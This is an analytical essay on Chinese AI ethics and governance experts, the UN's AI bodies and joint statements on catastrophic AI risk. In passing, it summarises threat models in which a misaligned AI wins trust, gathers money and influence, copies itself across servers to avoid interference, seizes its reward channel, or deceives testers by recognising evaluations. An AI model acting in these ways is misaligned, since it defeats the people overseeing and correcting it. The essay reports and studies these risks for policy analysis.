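| Risks to come | Keep researching risks from increasingly advanced AI | Neither underestimate nor exaggerate ethical risks |

In 2019 the committee treated control as a quality that engineers build into a product, like reliability. It called for control in its principle on *anquan* ("secure/safe" in New America's translation), which comes between the principles on privacy and shared responsibility. Future risks appear only at the end, under "agile governance", the idea that regulators should adjust as the technology changes.

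The wording on future risks is vaguer than in the Beijing AI Principles, which had mentioned AGI and superintelligence. Zeng led the drafting of the Beijing text and sat on the committee, so at least one member knew the more specific terms. Perhaps a ministry's committee wanted to avoid anything that sounded like science fiction, or other members did not share Zeng's interest.

### What "always under human control" meant in 2021

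In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) write that technical experts in China had worried about catastrophic risk since the late 2010s. They say this concern first appeared significantly in policy in the 2021 norms, with the clause "ensure that AI is always under human control". On this reading, an ethics committee under Xue wrote the first important Chinese policy text on loss of control.

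The surrounding text mostly supports a more modest reading. The clause ends a requirement that people be free to make their own decisions, accept or reject an AI service, and stop interacting with it or end its operation at any time. Under the next requirement, humans are ultimately responsible and must not evade investigation. The first article gives the document's purpose as promoting fairness, justice, harmony and security and avoiding bias, discrimination and leaks of private information. According to the announcement, the drafters had considered public concern about privacy, bias, discrimination and fairness. Neither the article nor the announcement mentions machines that resist their operators.

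The best evidence for this reading is a lecture Xue gave in Chinese in April 2024, translated by Geopolitechs (2024). He recalled that in 2020 some technical experts thought it too early to discuss governing AI at all, and that "we weren't as concerned" about the risks of AGI then. He said that ChatGPT had changed this. The committee published its norms in 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. By "we" he may have meant the whole field rather than his committee, but a chair who had recently overseen a clause against runaway AI would be unlikely to describe the period that way.

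The 2021 norms are weak evidence that the committee feared catastrophe at the time. They include a right to end an AI system's operation at any time, which is what safety researchers mean by an off switch, and this right would also cover a runaway superintelligence. Zeng had written about AGI since 2018, and his group now tests whether models obey an order to stop. When the norms came out, Rebecca Arcesati of Merics, a German think tank on China, told the South China Morning Post that the Chinese state was thinking very seriously about how AI would change society in the long term. But most of the drafters probably meant that a person should be able to refuse, leave or switch off an AI service and should answer for what it does. The norms do show that Chinese officials treated human control as part of ethics.

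### The paper on extreme risks

In 2023 Xue co-authored a far more specific paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023). It first circulated that October, and *Science* published the final version on 20 May 2024. Four of its 25 authors work in China: Xue, Gao, and the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both of Tsinghua. Singer and colleagues note that Xue has also signed two of the first three IDAIS joint statements.

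The paper mainly warns about AI that pursues goals by itself. People might deliberately give a system bad goals, and well-meaning developers might do so by accident in two ways. First, they train the system with a reward signal that captures only part of what they want, so it learns to follow the instruction literally rather than do what they intended. Second, their training data never covers every situation, so the system may behave unexpectedly in a new one.

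A capable system with the wrong goal could then win people's trust, acquire money, influence decision-makers and copy itself across servers to avoid interference. Even without such scheming, competing companies and armies may hand over more and more decisions to AI because checking its work is slow and expensive. Bengio and colleagues say that the result could be a huge loss of life and "the marginalization or extinction of humanity". They present each step as possible and argue for preparing, but they don't estimate how likely this outcome is.

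Xue and his co-authors estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications are about safety. They call on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They describe this share as comparable to spending on AI capabilities, which is true of a one-third share only if a good part of the budget goes to neither. The proposal groups safety and ethics in the same share of the budget. Their list of research problems also includes both, with reducing bias listed just above preventing AI systems from taking over the channel through which they receive their rewards.

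The proposals for governments are strict by the standards of any country in 2024:

- Rules should tighten automatically when AI reaches set levels of capability, and relax if progress slows.
- Developers of frontier AI should register key information about their systems, report incidents and give outside auditors full access from the start of development.
- Developers should also have to make a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that their plans keep risk within acceptable limits. The burden of proof would lie with them and not with the regulator.
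- For exceptionally capable systems, governments should be ready to license development, restrict what the systems may do, or halt them.
- Until such rules exist, companies should commit themselves in advance to specific safety measures if their models show specific dangerous abilities.

Bengio and colleagues also reject the choice between present and future harms. They write that discrimination and misinformation are already here, and that it is "not a question of either/or", because present and emerging risks often have similar mechanisms and solutions. Xue's co-authorship shows that he does not regard the subjects as rivals. It is not evidence of a distinctively Chinese view, since 21 of the authors work outside China, many of them in the countries where the dispute between ethics and safety researchers is worst.

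It is also hard to tell from the byline what each of the paper's 25 authors contributed. But Xue described the work to a Chinese audience before *Science* published it. In the April 2024 lecture, he said he had joined well-known experts on a paper for the journal, and that they thought it imperative to push for global governance because AGI might arrive much sooner than expected.

Earlier in that lecture, he had sorted the risks of AI by level. He listed algorithmic discrimination, false information and privacy breaches as risks to individuals, lost jobs and wider inequality as risks to society, and military uses as a risk to national security. At the highest level, he asked whether AGI might become uncontrollable and threaten the survival of human society. Because he said this himself, on a domestic platform, it is stronger evidence that he meets the strict test than his co-authorship is.

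### "AI Safety as Global Public Goods"

Two months after the *Science* paper, several Chinese institutions released the report "AI Safety as Global Public Goods" at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Singer and colleagues say that Xue was its lead drafter. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) lists eight authors before "et al." in its reference to the report, and Xue is not among them. Both can be right if he directed the drafting while others did most of the writing. In that case, the report is better evidence of his circle's views than of his own.

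Economists call something a public good, such as a stable climate, if nobody can keep others from enjoying it and one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. Blomquist and colleagues explain why the idea might fit AI safety. A company that makes its systems safer pays the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to others who paid nothing, including its competitors. Each company and each country therefore has a reason to wait for the others, and all of them end up with less safety than they would choose if they decided together.

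The fit is imperfect, and Blomquist and colleagues describe several of the difficulties. Some safety techniques also make AI more capable, so a government that shares them may give away a military advantage. If a company keeps a testing method secret, the method is not a public good. Making safety everyone's responsibility could also let the few companies and states at the frontier avoid their own responsibility.

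They also compare the Chinese report with three other international texts. An IDAIS statement from September 2024 concentrates on catastrophic risk and technical checks, while the Chinese report treats safety as one part of a comprehensive system of governance, alongside reliability and fairness, and emphasizes putting policy into practice. Jing Zhao and Kai Jia, who co-wrote the comparison, seem to have worked on the Chinese report too, so they should know what was in it. As the comparison describes it, the report adds little to the evidence that Xue fears catastrophe. It does include fairness under a title about *anquan*, which is consistent with the word's broad meaning.

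Xue's institute ran its own forum at the same conference, and the speakers similarly moved between subjects. According to the Institute for AI International Governance's *World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2024 • Forum on Frontier Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024), Yao spoke about existential threats and the tendency of large models to retain private data. Gao named unemployment, disorder and loss of control as the three major risks. By contrast, Xue's *Developing a Global Framework for AI Governance*, a book that draws on forums from 2022 to 2024, has separate chapters on AI ethics and AI safety. Xue evidently sees these as distinct subjects but thinks readers should know about both.

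### Loss of control and the motor car

At the end of July 2026, two texts by Xue appeared in China within days of each other: an interview with *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, and a lecture to a conference on the digital economy at Tsinghua. The two texts describe AI very differently.

In the interview, translated by Pekingnology (2026), Xue divides AI risks into three classes: malicious use or misuse, loss of control, and "systemic" risk, meaning AI's effects on various parts of society. He calls loss of control the most concerning. He says misuse and loss of control have already begun to emerge, while systemic risk is only starting to appear because society has not yet adopted AI on a large scale.

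This order is unusual. Critics of the 2023 pause letter saw social harms as real and present, and loss of control as a distraction. Xue puts the social effects last in time. He gives no example of control that people have already lost, so it is hard to know how literally to take him, but he clearly does not think ethics studies present harm and safety studies future harm.

The interviewer suggested that if AI is to be a partner, people may have to recognise it as an agent in its own right. Xue answered that humanity must keep ultimate control. He said concern was growing that frontier models had entered a dangerous phase, and that more people in the industry were asking whether to pause. When asked if a pause could work, he did not say, and instead described an AI that repeatedly improves itself without human engineers, so that nobody could know how capable it might become. He called this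 a stage "that must be avoided". His demand for control resembles the 2021 clause, but this time he specified the danger he feared.

Xue barely touches on any of this in the lecture. He criticises technological determinism, the belief that better technology brings social progress by itself. In Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026), a translation that he reviewed and revised, he argues that AI's abilities have advanced quickly while its use in most industries has disappointed. Software may read medical images better than doctors, but it is unclear who takes responsibility when a life is at stake. Californian officials once told him that self-driving lorries were technically ready for long-distance routes, but that they expected slow adoption because the drivers' unions were opposed.

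He explains the delay with the history of the car. For its first decade or two the car was a toy for the rich. Then Ford cut the price from $850 to $300 and governments built roads. Petrol stations, loans, insurance, driving licences and traffic lights followed. Cars reshaped cities, and the demand for oil reshaped world politics, only after these were in place. Xue thinks today's language models are like early engines, and that society still has to supply the physical infrastructure, institutions, organisations and culture that would make them useful.

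In the lecture, Xue treats ethics as part of the institutions. He wants fairness, transparency and explainability, which are now often slogans, to become technical requirements that can be measured and enforced. He lists liability rules, audits, certification and regulator-supervised trials as ways to do this. He also says humans should keep the final say over decisions, but he presents this as a rule for designing workplaces and does not mention catastrophe.

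Xue could consistently believe that AI will spread slowly through hospitals and haulage and that a laboratory might lose control of a system next year. But the car is a poor guide to loss of control, because a car cannot design its successor and was harmless until there were roads to drive it on. An AI that improved itself inside a data centre would need none of the licences or repair shops that slowed the spread of cars. The lecture gives good reasons to expect delays in AI's benefits, but they do not apply to the danger that worries Xue most.

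### Different audiences

Xue's record does not fit very well with the suspicion that he warns foreigners about extinction, because international conferences welcome such warnings, but talks to Chinese listeners about growth.

| Date | Occasion | Main subject | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Chinese conference on the digital economy | AI's development and its risks | A threat to human survival |
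| July 2024 | World AI Conference, Shanghai | Chinese regulation, the digital divide | Safety in general terms |
| July 2026 | His institute's international forum, Shanghai | Putting governance into practice | Not reported |
| July 2026 | Interview with *People's Daily* | Risks and China's role | The most worrying risk |
| July 2026 (published) | Tsinghua conference on the digital economy | Institutions and adoption | Only human control of decisions |

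Xue gave his two clearest warnings in Chinese to Chinese audiences, one of them in the Party's own newspaper. He has often been drier with international audiences. MIRI picked out his remark about fragmented agreements from the 2026 Capitol panel with Senator Sanders. At his institute's forum that July, he presented an index of national AI capacity covering 92 countries, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026), and argued that the main question was no longer whether to govern AI but how. Science and Technology Daily (2024) reported him discussing China's rules for algorithms, data and computing power at the 2024 Shanghai conference.

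The two lectures make the most useful comparison because they seem to come from the same conference series. In 2024 Xue lectured on the challenges of AI's development and talked about the survival of the human species. In 2026 his topic was AI's application in society, and he talked about petrol stations. A good innocent explanation for the difference is that he keeps to the topic he has agreed to speak on, and discusses control when an interviewer asks about it.

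The differences among his proposed remedies are harder to explain this way. The *Science* paper argues that voluntary measures fall short and that governments must be able to license or halt dangerous projects. In China in the spring of 2024, Xue recommended more safety research, international cooperation and self-regulation by companies on the model of civil aviation and nuclear power. In 2026 he raised the idea of a pause, but as a question other people were asking. He also praised China's leaders for their foresight and said that no other country guides AI so actively. As a State Council counsellor, he has obvious reasons not to demand publicly what the government has not adopted. But few people agree with every proposal in a paper with 25 authors, and Xue may prefer milder measures.

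### Regulation and values

Xue and Zeng have long worked together. The World Internet Conference (2026) lists Xue among the advisers at a March 2026 meeting on frontier AI risks that Zeng chaired. But they connect ethics with catastrophic risk differently. Zeng connects them through a theory of values, in which AI learns from people how to treat the weak, and he was studying AGI before he held most of his ethics posts. Xue says he came to the subject after ChatGPT, and he connects the two through regulation. In 2024 he named four problems that face anyone who governs AI: laws change more slowly than technology, companies and officials don't know each other's concerns, misuse takes few resources while prevention takes many, and no institution has authority over all the others. These problems apply to both a biased hiring program and an AI that rewrites itself, so a government that solved them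 would be better prepared for both. Xue's connection is stronger than Zeng's because it doesn't depend on any view of what machines learn from us. It is also much less specific to AI, since a regulator of banks or pesticides would recognise all four problems.

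## Zhang Linghan and the Chinese members of the UN's AI bodies

Zeng and Xue both pass the strict test, but they have sat on the same committee since 2019, so their cases don't show how many other experts China had to offer. The UN's choices provide a rough check, because it has chosen Chinese members for an AI body twice, in 2023 and 2026. If the same few people always get the seats, some names should be on both lists.

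Zeng and Zhang Linghan, a professor of law, sat on the UN Advisory Body. Wang Jian, a cloud-computing engineer, and Song Haitao, who runs an AI institute in Shanghai, now sit on the UN Scientific Panel. None of the four has sat on both bodies, but this is weaker evidence against a closed circle than it appears.

### The UN Advisory Body

In August 2023, the UN called for experts to join its High-level Advisory Body on AI. The body's draft slides, *Governing AI for Humanity*, give more than 1,800 nominees from 128 countries, while the UN's *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI* gives over 2,000 nominations. Either way, roughly one nominee in fifty got a seat. Secretary-General António Guterres announced the 39 members on 26 October. They came from 33 countries and served for a year as individuals, not as representatives of their governments or employers.

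A seat on the UN's AI advisory body shows very little about which dangers a member cares about, because the membership was very mixed. The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists the Emirati minister for AI, OpenAI's chief technology officer and a Franciscan friar. It also lists Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded a Cambridge centre on existential risk, and Abeba Birhane, who advised the Mozilla Foundation on AI accountability.

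At the launch, Guterres said that "without entering into a host of doomsday scenarios", it was already clear that malicious use of AI could undermine trust in institutions, social cohesion and democracy, according to the United Nations' *UN Secretary-General launches AI Advisory Body on risks, opportunities, and international governance* (2023). He did not ask the members to concentrate on extinction.

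*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, gives far more space to present harms than to extreme ones. The body's members thought a complete list of AI's risks would be "a fool's errand", so they sorted risks by who or what is vulnerable: individuals, politics and society, the economy, and the environment. The entries include discrimination, surveillance, election interference, concentrated power and water use. Extinction is not listed, and the nearest entries are the loss of human autonomy, lethal autonomous weapons, and AI's interaction with chemical, biological and nuclear systems.

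The members did discuss extreme dangers elsewhere in the report. They wrote that nobody understands AI's inner workings well enough to control its outputs fully or predict how it will evolve. They also said states should not automate decisions to kill, and should stop terrorists from acquiring powerful autonomous systems.

They also commissioned a poll of 348 AI experts in 68 countries, who rated how concerned they were that various harms would become much worse in the next 18 months. Of these experts, 78% were worried about damage to information, such as disinformation, 75% about states' use of AI in war, and 67% about discrimination. Fewer than half were worried about unintended autonomous actions. The pollsters' examples of these were loss of human control and deceptive behaviour by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves).

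The poll took place in May 2024 and covered only the period to the end of 2025, so it doesn't show how concerned respondents were about catastrophic risk overall. Someone who expected AI to escape human control in 2035 could honestly have answered "not concerned".

The report also does not show what Zeng or Zhang thinks, because it represents a majority consensus and the members state that none of them has to endorse every point. There is plenty of other evidence about Zeng, but any judgment about Zhang has to be based on her own career and remarks.

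### Zhang Linghan's career and her work on algorithms

Zhang earned her three law degrees at Jilin University, was a visiting scholar at Cornell, and became a professor at China University of Political Science and Law in Beijing. Her university profile lists her main subjects as algorithms, data and online platforms. She has written two books, one on regulating algorithms and one on liability for online virtual property. She sits on the council of a family law society.

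Zhang serves on committees that advise the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. TIME's *Zhang Linghan* (2024), from the magazine's list of influential people in AI, treats these posts as a sign of how highly Beijing values her expertise. She is also the first author of a draft AI law that a group of scholars proposed in 2024.

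The English half of Zhang's university profile lists her as a member of the "National Group of AI Ethics and Guidelines", but the Chinese half has no such entry. The name does not match any of the national committees on which Zeng and Xue sit. It could be a loose translation of one of them, or the name of a working group with little documentation in English. Membership of a national ethics body would fit the rest of her career, but it is not certain.

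The subject of her work is much clearer. In July 2026 she gave a long interview to The Paper, a Shanghai news site, which began with a case from the Hangzhou Internet Court. A user named Liang had asked an AI tool about university admissions. The tool gave faulty information and generated a promise of compensation, so Liang sued the company for the money. The court awarded Liang nothing, holding that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bind anyone by such a promise, and that the company had taken reasonable care.

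Zhang thinks cases like this expose a gap in the law. Courts often reject claims for the misuse of personal data because the victim cannot show a substantial loss. She wants legislators to recognise what she calls "data and information harm" (数据信息损害), meaning non-material injury from unlawful data collection, algorithmic discrimination or false generated content. Many of these injuries are small, hard to prove and spread over many people. She therefore proposes public-interest lawsuits on behalf of everyone affected, and standard compensation so that judges need not calculate each person's loss.

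Zhang raises similar concerns in the rest of the interview. Algorithms assign orders to delivery riders and drivers and fine them, often with no way to appeal. Zhang wants outside testers to check such systems for discrimination and invasions of privacy, and courts to make companies disclose the rules when a worker sues. She also wants public services that use AI to keep human staff available for old people who cannot use the technology. An American AI ethics researcher would recognise all of these subjects, even if Zhang approaches them as a lawyer and her title at the national ethics group is obscure.

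### What Zhang has said about loss of control

In November 2023, two weeks after Zhang's UN appointment, an interviewer asked her about an expert's comment in TIME that people in China voiced concern about advanced AI less often than people in the West. Zhang replied that China was still a follower in the AI industry, which made Western concern easier to understand, according to the Global Times' *Seeking AI cooperation within consensus* (2023). But she added that China attached importance to the security of AI, and cited its laws on data, recommendation algorithms and generated content.

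If people worry about advanced AI mainly when their own companies are building it, as the first part of that answer implies, concern in China should grow as Chinese companies catch up. By February 2025, Zhang thought they were catching up. She had just been to the Paris AI summit, where everyone was talking about the Chinese company DeepSeek, and said that foreigners now saw China as a technological match for the United States.

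Yet her own subjects had hardly changed. In Liu (2025), *巴黎AI峰会与会中国专家接受《环球时报》专访*, an interview about the summit, she talks about DeepSeek's openness, the lack of leadership in international AI governance, and the future of work. In the same article, Duncan Cass-Beggs, who runs a programme on global AI risks at a Canadian think tank, clearly warns that people may create extremely powerful systems without knowing how to control them. A careless count of such warnings could easily credit his to her.

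Zhang came closest to addressing catastrophic risk in February 2026, when she said that the new UN Scientific Panel could help trigger a coordinated response in "a global AI crisis" (Li, 2026, *Candidates for UN's AI panel include two Chinese scientists*). She may have meant a system that had escaped human control, but the phrase could equally well describe a cyberattack or a financial crash, so the remark does not pass the strict test.

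Five months later, an interviewer from The Paper asked Zhang who should be responsible when an AI agent that can book tickets, transfer money or negotiate for its user does something bad on its own initiative. Zhang said a court should first ask whether a person had really, clearly and continuously authorised the act, since agreeing once to general terms does not authorise everything an agent might do. If the agent went beyond its authority, the court should look past the user to the companies that supplied the model, ran the platform and built the application. It should ask whether they had set limits on risk, blocked actions outside those limits, required a second confirmation for dangerous steps and left a way for a human to intervene. Responsibility would then depend on how much control each party had, whether it was careless, what it gained and how far it caused the damage.

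A safety researcher would want the same blocks and confirmations, but Zhang uses them to decide who pays after something goes wrong. Liability can make companies more careful, but only about damage that leaves someone to sue and that a company could afford. It is therefore poor protection against human extinction, and nothing in her answer suggests she meant it for that purpose.

None of these remarks is specific enough, and neither is her call to regulate military AI, which TIME mentions without naming a catastrophe she fears. Zhang may have signed or said something more explicit elsewhere. On this evidence, though, she is an expert on the ethics and law of AI who has not warned of extinction, despite several good opportunities to do so.

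### The UN Scientific Panel

The Advisory Body recommended creating the Scientific Panel. According to Minkara (2026), of the UN's information centre in Washington, a resolution of 26 August 2025 established the panel to produce an annual, evidence-based assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The resolution authorised an open call for candidates. Guterres then recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them on 12 February 2026 for three years.

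Such appointments often go through without a vote, but the United States asked for a recorded one. Its representative called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The Assembly approved the list as a whole by 117 votes to 2, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The only objection to an individual that UNRIC reports came from Ukraine's representative, who accused the Russian member of close links to Russian state institutions. China's representative asked the panel to make capacity-building (helping poorer countries develop and use AI) a "core issue".

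The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, lead author of the paper on extreme risks that Xue co-wrote, and Maria Ressa, a Filipina journalist and Nobel laureate who campaigns for reliable information. The panel had only a few months to write its preliminary report, which came out on 1 July 2026, in time for a UN dialogue in Geneva the next week. Kawamori (2026) introduced that meeting in *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* by asking whether AI could benefit everyone safely and fairly without catastrophic harm.

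Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) summarises the findings under six themes:

- AI's abilities are improving faster than people can measure or govern them, partly because models may deceive their testers or recognise a test.
- A few companies and countries control the most capable systems.
- AI serves some languages and regions far better than others.
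- The technology brings benefits only where skills, data and institutions support it.
- Agents that act with little supervision could cause loss of control, cyberattacks and failures of human oversight.
- Generated content and personalised persuasion may damage public trust.

Loss of control is thus part of one theme out of six, and most of the others would fit in a report on AI ethics. The panel still gave it more prominence than the experts polled in 2024, who considered it among the least worrying harms. AI agents had also become far more capable since that poll. The panel listed the misuse of AI for chemical and biological weapons among the subjects on which evidence is lacking. Its remit excludes military AI, so it cannot address the question that took up much of Zeng's Security Council briefing.

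### Wang Jian and Song Haitao

Wang was the founder and architect of Alibaba Cloud, the computing arm of the Chinese internet company Alibaba. He is a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering and has directed Zhejiang Lab, a research organisation, since July 2023. The United Nations' *Panel Members* describes him only by these posts and a science foundation he set up in 2017.

Song works on robots and industrial AI. In 2019 he returned to Shanghai Jiao Tong University, where he had studied, to set up the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, which the university and the city government jointly support. According to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Global Top 40! United Nations Announces Membership List* (2026), the institute has helped start more than 20 technology companies, and Song's team has helped draft over 100 standards. He also co-leads a national working group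 on standards for humanoid robots.

Neither man's UN biography mentions an ethics post or a statement about catastrophic risk, nor does the university's much longer account of Song. The UN biographies are only a few sentences long, so the omissions are weak evidence, especially for Wang. The closest item in either man's record is Song's work on safety requirements for humanoid robots, which has no obvious connection with human extinction.

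The panel's report discusses loss of control, but it doesn't count here as a personal warning from Wang or Song, because all 40 members became co-authors by taking their seats. Xue gets credit for a paper with 25 authors because he chose to join it and then gave the same warning in his own lecture.

| Member | UN body | Field | Ethics post | Specific warning of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
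| Zeng Yi | Advisory Body | Brain-inspired AI | Several | Yes |
| Zhang Linghan | Advisory Body | Law | Reported, but the body is unclear | Not in the remarks above |
| Wang Jian | Scientific Panel | Cloud computing | None in his UN biography | None in his UN biography |
| Song Haitao | Scientific Panel | Robotics, industrial AI | None in either biography | None in either biography |

Under the strict rule, only Zeng certainly has a dual role.

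### How large is the pool?

The UN filled four seats with four different Chinese experts, which is modest evidence that it had many to choose from. Suppose it picked two people at random in 2023 and two at random in 2026, from the same pool of serious candidates. The chance of getting four different people would be 40% with six candidates and 81% with twenty, so the actual result is about twice as likely with the larger pool.

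Even that is too generous, because the UN probably did not choose at random. Nobody from any country sat on both bodies. Some former members would surely have been strong candidates for the panel, so perhaps few of them wanted another term, or the UN preferred new people. If the UN deliberately avoided former members, a pool of only four Chinese candidates would have been enough to supply two new ones, and we can learn almost nothing about China from the turnover.

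The two bodies also needed different expertise. The Advisory Body had to propose institutions and rules, which suited Zhang, a law professor who had worked on Chinese legislation. The Scientific Panel assesses evidence and does not recommend policies, which may explain why Zhang is not on it. That hardly explains why Zeng is not on it either, since he is a computer scientist who tests models for dangerous behaviour, but he may not have applied.

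Governments may also have had more influence over the panel than over the Advisory Body. Guterres chose the Advisory Body's members, whereas the General Assembly had to approve the panel's, and Ukraine's representative described the Russian member as Russia's nominee. It is unclear whether Beijing nominated Wang and Song. If it did, their selection is better evidence of whom the Chinese government wanted on the panel than of whom the UN knew about.

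The UN lists are slight evidence against an expert pool so small that the same people fill every seat, but they are consistent with the seats going to different people who all have ties to the state. Zeng works for a state academy, Zhang advises two ministries, Wang belongs to the Academy of Engineering, and Song runs an institute backed by Shanghai's government.

Zhang's case also makes it harder to explain dual roles by selection alone. She has ministry posts, a UN seat and invitations abroad, and an interviewer once asked her why China seemed less worried about advanced AI. If being selected were enough to make an ethics expert warn of extinction, she should be doing so. Official favour may well have helped Zeng reach the Security Council, but it does not explain what he said there.

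## Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and the joint statements on catastrophic risk

Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin are computer scientists at Tsinghua University, and neither became known for work in ethics or law. In 2023 they helped found the IDAIS dialogues, and they have since signed most of the prominent joint warnings about advanced AI with Chinese signatories. If China has a separate group that worries about catastrophe and leaves ethics to others, Yao and Zhang would probably belong to it.

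For many of the Chinese scholars who signed the statements alongside Yao and Zhang, a signature is the only public evidence of concern about extreme risks, so it helps to know how they came to sign.

### Andrew Yao and the missing guarantee

Yao won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, in 2000 for work on the theory of computation. One of his best-known puzzles is how two millionaires can learn which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. After a long career in the United States, he moved to Tsinghua and later gave up his American citizenship. TIME's *Andrew Yao* credits him with setting up four AI institutes across China since 2018, and his former students founded the facial-recognition company Megvii and the self-driving company Pony.ai. Twenty years after his return, he wrote to Xi Jinping that he wanted to contribute to China's "great rejuvenation". Xi praised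 him in reply and urged him to help make the country self-reliant, according to Ling's *Xi acclaims AI expert Andrew Yao who renounced US citizenship*.

*AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (Jin, 2025) reports a July 2025 interview with the news service Yicai. In it Yao, a theorist, said that AGI was arriving faster than expected, and that safety was critical because AI, unlike traditional algorithm design, lacks theoretical guarantees. A theorist can prove that a sorting program will put any list in order, including lists that nobody has tried. A cryptographer can often show that breaking a code would require solving a mathematical problem that experts believe to be intractable. Nobody can yet prove anything comparable about how a large language model will behave. Its developers can find faults by testing it, but testing cannot show that none are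 left.

This alone does not show that AI could be catastrophic, since people fly in aeroplanes and take medicines without a proof of that kind, because long testing has made them reasonably safe. But Yao had given a reason a month earlier to think that testing will fail for AI. "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people," he said, in a remark that MIRI quotes, and he called for attention to "existential risks". If a system can tell when someone is testing it and behaves well only then, good test results are weak evidence that it is safe. Yao's remark easily passes the strict test for concern with catastrophic risk, and it explains why he cares so much about proof.

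### Zhang Ya-Qin on registration and shutdown

Zhang Ya-Qin was president of the internet company Baidu before he became founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). His own remarks are often too general to pass the strict test. After the first IDAIS meeting, he said it was "crucial" for governments and companies to invest heavily in the safety of frontier AI, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. He passes because of what he has signed, including the 2023 statement on extinction. Like Yao and Xue, he also co-authored the *Science* paper on extreme risks.

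A more detailed Chinese text on the website of Tsinghua AIR proposes that governments set red lines for AI and require registration of systems above certain levels of capability, including open-source copies and modified versions. If a system crossed a red line, its operators would have to shut it down at once, together with every copy. The text also estimates that AI offers at least a hundred times the business opportunity of the personal computer.

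One can reasonably expect a technology to be both lucrative and dangerous. The demand to shut down every copy is harder to meet in practice. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can download them and run the model privately. Officials can use a register to see which models exist, but not to find every copy. The scientists at the fifth IDAIS meeting acknowledged this in 2026 when they described such releases as irreversible and asked for testing beforehand.

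Neither Yao nor Zhang is known to have held a post with an ethics mandate. Their IDAIS biographies list deanships, chairs and prizes, and their roles in safety institutes do not count as ethics posts. Both may well have sat on an internal research ethics committee, as many deans do, but of the two fields, the public record shows them holding roles only in catastrophic risk.

### Gao Wen's 2021 paper and Huang Tiejun

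Some Chinese computer scientists were writing about dangerous AGI well before IDAIS. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2021) appeared in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering more than a year before ChatGPT. Its most senior author is Gao Wen, who lectured the Communist Party's Politburo on AI in 2018 and directs a large state laboratory in Shenzhen. His co-authors are Liu Yuqing, Zhang Yuhuai, Duan Peiqi, Shi Boxin, Yu Zhaofei and Huang Tiejun.

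Gao and his co-authors see three sources of danger in AGI. People cannot explain how its models reach their results, its algorithms and hardware may fail, and it may develop an autonomous consciousness that people cannot control. They propose to assess a system by its abilities, its motivations and its behaviour, since a very able system with harmless aims calls for different treatment from a weak one with bad aims. Their countermeasures depend on the stage of development:

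- During research, scientists should improve theoretical verification, build models that people can interpret, strictly constrain the system's basic values and standardise the technology.
- During use, developers should guard against human misuse, choose the system's motivations and give it human values.
- Throughout, countries should cooperate and train more specialists.

The paper's weak point is its treatment of consciousness. A system pursuing a badly specified goal could resist its operators without being conscious, so a laboratory that waited for signs of consciousness might watch for the wrong thing. The proposed remedies still hold up fairly well, because interpretable models and carefully chosen goals would help whether or not a system is conscious. But the paper only sets out a research programme, and it leaves open the hard part, which is how to constrain a system's values.

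Huang Tiejun, who co-wrote this paper, has also worked on AI ethics. He has chaired the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), one of the bodies behind the Beijing AI Principles. In 2020 he wrote *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* with Wu Wenjun and Gong Ke. *Ethical Principles* surveys the ethical guidelines published by Chinese governments, research bodies and companies, and the technical projects meant to put them into practice. He co-wrote the two papers a year apart. He also meets the strict definition of a dual role, because he was listed as a member of the national AI governance committee in 2019.

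If Huang was still a member in 2021, when the committee wrote that AI should always remain under human control, at least two of its experts, he and Zeng, had already written about AGI as a danger. That would make it a little more likely that some of the drafters were thinking of AI escaping human control as well as a user's right to switch a service off.

### Seven joint statements

Chinese scientists have put their names to seven prominent joint statements on extreme AI risks since 2023.

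| Date | Statement | Main demands | Signatories working in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Statement on extinction | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Include Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng |
| October 2023 | IDAIS-Oxford | Register and audit advanced models; shut down unsafe ones | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng, Zhang HongJiang |
| March 2024 | IDAIS-Beijing | Set red lines that no AI system may cross | 13, including Yao, Xue, Zeng and Huang |
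| September 2024 | IDAIS-Venice | Prepare for emergencies; make developers show that systems are safe | 11 or 12, including Yao, Xue and Zeng |
| July 2025 | IDAIS-Shanghai | Guard against deceptive AI; make red lines verifiable | 15, including Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue |
| October 2025 | Superintelligence statement | Halt work on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe, and public support | Include Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin |
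| April 2026 | IDAIS-London | Prevent AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological attacks | Include Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin |

The extinction statement commits its signatories to less than the other joint statements do. Someone could sign it and still oppose every proposed regulation. The Center for AI Safety, the American non-profit that published it, kept it to one sentence that ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center wanted to make severe risks easier to discuss.

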